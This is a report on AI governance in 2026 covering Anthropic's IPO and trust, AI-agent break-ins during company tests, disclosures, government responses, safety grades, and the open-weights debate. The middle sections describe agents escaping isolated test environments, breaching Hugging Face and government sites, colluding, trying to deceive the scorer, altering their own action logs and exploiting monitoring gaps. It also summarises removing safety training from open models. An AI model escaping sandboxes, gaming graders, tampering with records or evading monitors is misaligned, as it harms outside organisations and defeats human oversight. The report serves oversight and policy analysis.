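Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It filed publicly on 26 October and sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in November, raising a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar rights.

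The money makes Anthropic less dependent on any single investor. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the sale. But it has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Only $69.8 billion of that is due within twelve months, so Anthropic could survive a short pause, but it could not easily survive a long period without growth, even if its trustees wanted one.

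Many employees also have more to lose from a pause now that they can sell their shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, and most other restrictions end within 180 days. At OpenAI in 2023, employees who expected to sell shares soon helped defeat the board. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should make them less sensitive to the share price. Dario Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so he would keep around $4 billion.

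The listing has made it easier for shareholders to sue. Shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of the shares to bring a claim that directors failed to balance profit and purpose, but once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% would have cost about $22 billion. Both a charity worried about AI safety and a hedge fund that thinks Anthropic is too cautious could now afford to bring such a claim.

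Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the company may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This should make it harder for investors to complain later that they expected profit to come first. The risk factors, which run to about 94 pages, include the possibility that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too large to insure. Liability law works worst in such cases.

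On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also promised not to bend to business or political pressure. This sounds closer to Anthropic's 2023 safety policy than to its 2026 one. But Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does so together. Amodei set no test for when a model is safe enough and gave nobody the power to enforce his promises.

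### Whether the trust has overruled management

The trust has elected directors and replaced trustees, but there is no publicly known case of it overruling Anthropic's management, delaying a model or reversing a decision. This is only weak evidence that the trust is powerless, because Anthropic never expected it to intervene in daily business, and trustees who persuade managers in private would leave no public trace.

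The revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy was the best opportunity so far to see whether the trust would resist. According to TIME, the board approved the new version unanimously, so any directors the trust had elected would have voted for it. The trustees may have found Anthropic's reasons convincing, or they may have decided that the founders would win anyway. Anthropic has also put its principles ahead of its own interests, as in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, but that shows what its managers are willing to do and is little evidence of what the trust would do.

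Using the trust's power could also backfire. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that OpenAI's mission guardians harmed investors and undermined the mission itself. Anthropic's trustees know what happened to the directors who dismissed Altman, and may hesitate to provoke a similar fight.

Outsiders could judge the trust much better if they could read the whole trust agreement and an annual statement from the trustees. The statement could list the information they asked for and did not get, the objections they raised and what the company did in response, while leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. Outsiders would also benefit from knowing how the trust's directors voted on major releases and whether the nominating committee had ever rejected the trust's choice for the seventh seat. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who could check its safety tests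 but would not necessarily see what happens between the trustees and the board.

The listing will provide some of this evidence. American securities rules require a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement with the company, the company must also describe the disagreement. A director elected by the trust could therefore make a dispute over safety public by resigning. The rules do not cover the trustees, who could leave without explaining why.

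## How AI companies handled the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems. An AI agent is a model that operates a computer by itself, choosing and carrying out many steps to reach a goal. No federal AI law in the United States specified when the companies had to stop a test, whom they had to warn or what they had to publish. The companies decided most of this themselves, so their conduct is some of the best evidence on whether AI companies can regulate themselves.

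### What happened

The best-documented break-in was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was using computers it had tried to isolate from the internet to test how well its models could attack software. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed them to do this. They were trying to pass the test, and most of the tasks they discussed with one another were ones that no OpenAI model had solved.

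On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model saw no personal health records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company's agents also accessed data on other Australian websites, and at least five of the sites, including the Medicare portal, belonged to federal and state governments.

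Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered outside companies' systems during tests. Claude got into three organisations' systems after Anthropic gave it internet access by mistake, Braddish reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*. The tests dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta later reported that one of its models had hacked another company after a similar mistake, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

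The dates of OpenAI's two main cases show how differently it handled them.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, while reviewing old training records |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July | August |
| When OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| When the public learned of it | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |
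| Who investigated | OpenAI and its advisers, METR and Redwood Research, a US Senate subcommittee | OpenAI, an Australian government task force, a parliamentary inquiry |

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test itself, where agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed the service, a second alert led staff to evidence that the agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

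These dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. According to the report, the leaders who dealt with the July alert did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The people at OpenAI who had the information were therefore not the ones with the authority to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing the signs and failing to act on them. Failing to act is the more serious criticism, because the staff on call in June had already traced the activity to the right test.

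OpenAI also ran the test without safeguards that it uses for its customers. It had a good reason to remove the filters that stop a model from attacking software, since it wanted to measure what the model could do without them. But agents can be monitored without making them less capable. OpenAI had better monitoring available and had not applied it to its own laboratory. When it later ran its automatic review system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

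Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed its agent's hacking only well after the threat was over, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

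Hugging Face deserves only part of the credit for the discovery. On 19 July another alert showed that agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, and staff who investigated found stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later, which is quick for a corporate security disclosure.

### Eighty-four days

The Australian government waited much longer to be told. OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI had learned of the breach in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the breach for 44 to 74 days, and the company then chose to wait another 10 to 40 days before reporting it.

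OpenAI eventually reported its breach of an Australian government site by emailing a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public 13 days later and told Sam Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Zimmermann (2026) in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports him saying that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts instead of calling ministers. He said OpenAI had been trying to devise "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". The explanation is plausible, but it means a foreign government's right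 to know about a break-in depended on a standard that a private company was still working out.

Kwon agreed that the agency that runs Medicare might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since it could have kept quiet with little risk. It also shows how much the victims of such accidents depend on the developer to tell them, since it may be the only party that knows what happened.

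OpenAI now says it will notify those affected immediately, even when its information is incomplete. It told the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. It was also spending over $500,000 a day to search records going back to November 2025 for more incidents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches there.

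### What the companies stopped

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test that had led to the break-in. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible and locked away copies of the model's weights. It then paused training for two weeks on some models intended for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

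On 20 September a configuration error gave another research model limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic halted cyber evaluations run by outside firms and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

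The training pauses were short, and OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September, about six weeks after it admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned product without being ordered to by a regulator, while its competitors kept releasing theirs.

Before resuming training in October, OpenAI moved the work to offline environments and had its own agents attack them. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before resuming training. It published this account on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted.

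A day earlier METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had reported other weaknesses from a pilot review at OpenAI. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, so OpenAI alone decided that it was safe to continue.

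### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days in total at the company and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

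OpenAI's technical report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack, think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Their explanation is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests to decide whether a model is safe. The agents also altered parts of the records of their actions, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined.

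OpenAI set limits on the inquiry. It could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important that they could not describe, and they reported that it had not. They mainly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. They could establish what the agents did but did not assess whether managers should have stopped the tests in June.

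A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. Airlines and manufacturers help the board, but they do not decide what it may examine or publish.

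METR also wants outsiders to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The main objection is that each additional person with access to a dangerous model could leak or misuse it. Companies could reduce this risk by giving investigators access on company premises, as OpenAI did in August.

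### Two calls for a slower pace

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Employees in the industry also called for a slower pace in the letter "Pacing the Frontier".

Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's steps on its own. Altman agreed with Amodei's essay and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*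 (2026).

Admitting evaluators is the easiest of the three steps, because a company can do it without slowing its training. Coordination is harder because each company would have to trust its rivals to slow down too, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break competition law unless a government approved it. Amodei's argument is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause alone, but it makes any slowdown depend on companies such as Meta that do not think one is needed.

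### What governments did

The American government has shown it can stop a release quickly. On 12 June it barred Anthropic, on national security grounds, from providing its Mythos model to foreigners, and it lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It relied much more on the companies' cooperation when it responded to the break-ins.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*,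 2026). On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

The accord might still be useful, because an auditor who reports to a board committee could have told OpenAI's directors about the June alert, which the company's own staff did not recognise as serious. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace an inconvenient one, and the public benefits only if someone publishes the findings.

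The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has legal powers that the accord lacks. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) says the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could have a case against a developer that advertised safety precautions and secretly ignored them. Its case would be much weaker if the developer had promised nothing.

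Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation on 9 September. He accused OpenAI of recklessly continuing its tests when it knew the agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the METR and Redwood inquiry did not determine when OpenAI learned of this. OpenAI's own report partly supports Hawley, because it says staff traced the activity to the test on 27 June and let it run. The report does not show that senior managers knowingly accepted the risk.

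The same day, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI said it would welcome such a law. A duty to report break-ins is unlikely to shield OpenAI from competition, even if some other rules protect incumbents, because it would place little burden on a developer that has no break-ins to report.

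### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, grades the safety practices of leading developers twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies in six areas, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Grades run from A+ to F, and the overall score uses the US grade-point scale, on which a C is worth 2.0. The table compares the results in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) with those in the previous edition (2025).

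| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Governance and accountability, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C- | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | F | F |
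| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, though its score changed by only 0.03 points. xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65. No company received higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

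The grades depend partly on how much a company publishes. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and all four finished among the bottom five. Mistral objected that the method does not suit developers of open models. The reviewers finished before anyone knew about the summer's break-ins, so the grades do not reflect them. Experts who rely on public documents and company answers also cannot see decisions like the one OpenAI's staff made to let the test continue. The report came out ten days later and gave OpenAI a C+ in risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

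A newer index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), tests how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The results are useful to customers choosing a model, but they provide little evidence of how a company behaves in its laboratory, where OpenAI's agents were running without the usual safeguards.

### Whether the companies deserve credit

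OpenAI's defenders can point to several things the company did voluntarily. It told organisations about break-ins they might never have noticed, published a detailed account of its own mistakes, let outsiders read its agents' transcripts and gave up a planned release. A company that cared only about its reputation would probably have disclosed less.

But OpenAI did most of this after Hugging Face had caught the agents. It found the Medicare breach two months after the model had entered the portal, in a review that followed the Hugging Face case. It also chose when to pause, what the investigators could examine and when to resume. Its managers made good decisions in September, but they may not do so next time, when they may be under more pressure and can change the rules again.

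The accidents also did the companies little visible financial harm. In November OpenAI was seeking money at a much higher valuation than in May, and Anthropic completed its record share sale. This weakens the claim that companies cannot afford to pause for a few weeks. It equally weakens the claim that investors will punish carelessness, since they appear to have treated the break-ins as a minor problem.

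The known damage was small, so disclosing it carried fairly little risk. If an agent had shut down a hospital, OpenAI would have faced large compensation claims and perhaps criminal charges, and its lawyers would have had strong reasons to advise silence. Even so, the companies that searched their records and published the results in 2026 faced hearings and bad publicity, while a company that never searches finds nothing to disclose. A legal duty to look for such incidents and report them by a fixed deadline would remove the advantage of not searching.

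## Meta's open models and the dispute over openness

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible. A developer can't do that once it has published a model's weights. Supporters of openness accept this loss of control because they are more afraid of a few companies deciding what everyone else's AI may do. Among large American companies, Meta has been the most prominent advocate of openness, but it has changed its practice twice.

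### Open weights, open source and open research

Open source requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

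The definition does not require developers to release the training data itself, because they cannot lawfully publish some kinds, such as medical records. Critics find this too lenient. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code.

Open research means publishing methods and results. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers needs only a model's weights. A rival developer gains more from the code and the research, if it has the chips to use them.

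Meta called its Llama models open source, but they did not meet the definition. The training data was secret, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission to use the models, a condition that affected only its largest competitors. Apertus, a Swiss model built with public money, comes much closer to meeting the definition.

### Meta's record

Meta first offered Llama's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked them online within about a week. From July 2023, most companies could use new versions for free. A year later, Zuckerberg argued in an open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", that open models would spread the benefits of AI, prevent a few companies from concentrating power, and be safer because more people could examine them.

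Zuckerberg also gave commercial reasons. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Since Meta did not sell access to models, giving them away would cost it little revenue. Doubters thought Meta was late to AI and wanted to weaken the leaders with a free alternative, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024). Principle and self-interest both favoured openness at that point, so we can't tell from the Llama releases which mattered more to Meta.

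Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta spent heavily that year on a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might release less.

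The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. Fortune (2026) called it more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold, though Meta hoped to open later versions. Meta then began selling access, and for Muse Spark 1.2 it offered a cheaper tier to users who let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers. This tier charged $0.10 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), less than a tenth of the standard price (DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*). Meta could not collect this data from people who ran a model on their own machines.

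On 10 August 2026 Meta changed direction again. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small 30-billion-parameter model, and Zuckerberg promised more open releases in a second long letter. On 15 October it published a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026)). This was Muse Spark 1.2 under a new name, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. Meta had launched its strongest models on 12 October, and outsiders can use those only through Meta's own services (Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026)).

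Meta therefore gives away an older model and sells the newest one. The free model attracts developers and puts pressure on competitors' prices, and the closed one brings in revenue. Meta can afford low prices for both because advertising pays for its research, an advantage that *Meta Sparks A Price War* says Meta shares with Google. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that Zuckerberg's August letter never mentions advertising.

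The commercial explanation fits this sequence better than safety does, because by October Meta had something stronger to sell. Safety explains it poorly because the model Meta kept closed in April was weaker than the one it opened in October. Meta gave the October model extra safety training and says the model met the thresholds in its own framework, but Meta could have done the same in April.

In the August letter Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. He wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. A board that can reject a release is an improvement on leaving the decision to the chief executive. But Zuckerberg still decides who sits on the board, so directors who blocked a release he wanted could lose their seats.

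### The case for openness

Zuckerberg's main argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* is that the danger of superintelligence lies in one person, company, government or AI system having far more of its power than everyone else. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, for example, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about computer security and business.

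The argument supports wide access, which does not require open weights. Most people would use Meta's AI through an agent that runs on Meta's computers. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that a personal agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms does not give people personal control over AI. Someone who downloads the weights has more control, because Meta cannot later change that copy, raise its price or cut off access to it.

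This kind of independence matters most to people outside the United States. The American government's June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model would not have affected a company that relied on downloaded weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models (*Media Monitor* (2026)).

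Open models also save customers money. The European online bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Customers who stay with a closed model also benefit if its owner lowers the price to keep them. Some large companies still pay more for closed models to get support and the best performance.

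Open models also allow outside scrutiny. Researchers can examine a model's internal computations, retrain it to see which behaviour survives, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. A closed developer can forbid such experiments or withdraw the version that researchers studied. But a model's weights are much harder to study than computer code. Nobody can find a hidden flaw by reading through 816 billion numbers, and without the training data nobody can fully check what the model learned from.

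Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models, Philip Rathle of the database company Neo4j told Cybernews. Access rules meant to keep dangerous abilities from attackers had left Hugging Face with weaker tools than its attacker.

### Ben Goertzel's decentralised AGI

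Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, wants more than published weights. In 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET, a network on which developers sell one another AI services for a cryptocurrency. He hopes AGI will emerge from open software running on many people's machines, so that it has no single owner. He points to the internet and Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, as examples to follow.

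Goertzel expects an AGI to take on the purposes of the people who build and use it. Companies and governments now use AI largely for advertising, surveillance, weapons and financial trading, which he considers a bad upbringing for a mind that may become more capable than ours. A network whose members also used it for medicine, education and science would expose the AGI to a wider range of human purposes. A government could not seize the network by raiding one building, nor could a board sell it.

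The same design would make the system very hard to stop. OpenAI could suspend a dangerous model in July because it controlled every copy. On Goertzel's network, thousands of people, including some who profited from running their machines, would have to agree to switch them off. Control can also be concentrated even when the hardware is decentralised. If holders of a cryptocurrency vote in proportion to how much they own, a few wealthy buyers can take over.

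Training a large model on widely separated machines is also technically difficult, because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data, which they do far faster inside one data centre than over the internet. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a model this way in 2024, but the model had only 10 billion parameters. Goertzel doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and is working on a design that combines neural networks with logical reasoning. If that design needs far less computing power, slow connections would matter much less, but his approach has not yet produced a system that competes with frontier models.

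### What a developer gives up

Dario Amodei described the main objection to open weights at a US Senate hearing in 2023. The owner of a closed model can watch how people use it, suspend a customer and change the model's behavior. After an uncontrolled release, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*.

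The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters questions and answers, and can close the accounts of users who keep trying. Someone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the filters and has no account to lose. That leaves only the trained refusals, which retraining can remove. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) did this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without much loss of ability. The extra safety training that Meta gave Muse Spark Open will deter casual misuse, but a skilled attacker would try to undo it first.

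Developers can make this harder. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, far more than models with ordinary safeguards. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, and the method would be much harder to apply to hacking, where an attacker needs the same skills as an ordinary programmer.

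Zuckerberg compares open models with open-source software, which he says is more secure because many people find its flaws and everyone can install the fixes. The comparison works for a company protecting its own systems, since it wants the newest version, but not for a criminal, who can keep using the old version with its safeguards removed.

He is also less worried about biological weapons than most of his critics. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, that governments should control physical materials rather than knowledge, and that developers should change course if harmful examples begin to appear. The last point is difficult to reconcile with open weights, because an open developer, unlike a closed one, can't change course on models already in use and can only withhold the next one.

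Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks commercial motives explain the warnings. In November 2026 he accused Amodei of exaggerating the danger for years so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would stay in control. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Anthropic would gain if free competitors disappeared, but Meta gains from giving models away and Nvidia from selling the chips that run them. These commercial interests are a reason to look for independent evidence.

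### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes weighing evidence of harm by a model's marginal risk, meaning the harm that its release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older models and ordinary tools such as search engines. An analyst names the threat, estimates the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added harm, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions.

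Suppose 100 criminal groups try to break into hospitals each year, and ten succeed with the tools they have. After the release of a new open model, 13 succeed. The marginal risk is three break-ins, even if all 13 groups used the new model. If hospitals also use the model to repair their software, and only eight groups succeed, the release has made hospitals safer.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier research, they found that most studies had not measured marginal risk. They judged that risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but substantial for fake sexual images of real people, so their method doesn't always favour openness.

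Their judgement about software flaws dates from 2024, and models have become much better at hacking since then. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, was about to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. It was still better than earlier open models, and its safeguards did not block offensive work, according to The Decoder.

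K3 adds little risk from attackers who can already trick a stronger closed model into helping them, but more from those whom closed models' filters would stop. The second case seems more relevant to ordinary criminals, because refusals slow them down and their accounts with closed-model providers may leave a trail. Anthropic argued in September that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it.

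Judging each release by its marginal risk also fails to limit the total risk from a series of releases, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each add three successful break-ins a year, each one looks tolerable compared with its predecessor, but together they add 30. Regulators would need to limit the total as well as the increase. The method is least useful for rare catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, because nobody can wait to collect data on them.

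### Openness and the race

Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examines how openness affects AI developers. Bostrom thought more openness would mostly be good in the short term because it spreads useful technology. He worried that just before someone builds advanced AI, sharing code, research and perhaps information about capabilities could narrow the gap between rivals.

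Suppose the leading developer is a year ahead and needs six months to make its system safe. It can take that time and still finish first. If it has published its methods and weights, rivals may be only two months behind, and it would lose its lead by taking the six months. A developer that believes the winner will gain enormous power may then skip the safety work. Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its revised safety policy, promising to delay a dangerous model only if the company has a significant lead.

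Still, Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and about a project's goals was probably good in the long term as well, because safety methods help whoever wins and clear goals can make others less afraid of the winner. He also recognised that secrecy could help one group monopolise advanced AI. A lead over competitors lets a careful developer slow down, but it also gives a reckless or power-hungry developer more freedom.

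In his August letter, Zuckerberg hopes that several leading developers will keep one another in check, but he also writes that a lead of even two months is incredibly valuable and that delaying American releases by a month could add significant risk. Developers who believe this will find it hard to take precautions that delay them by more than a few weeks.

### How far open models lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by four months on average, or eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months and about seven points.

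AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measured only cyber skills and found that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Open models have caught up somewhat on hacking while falling slightly further behind in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

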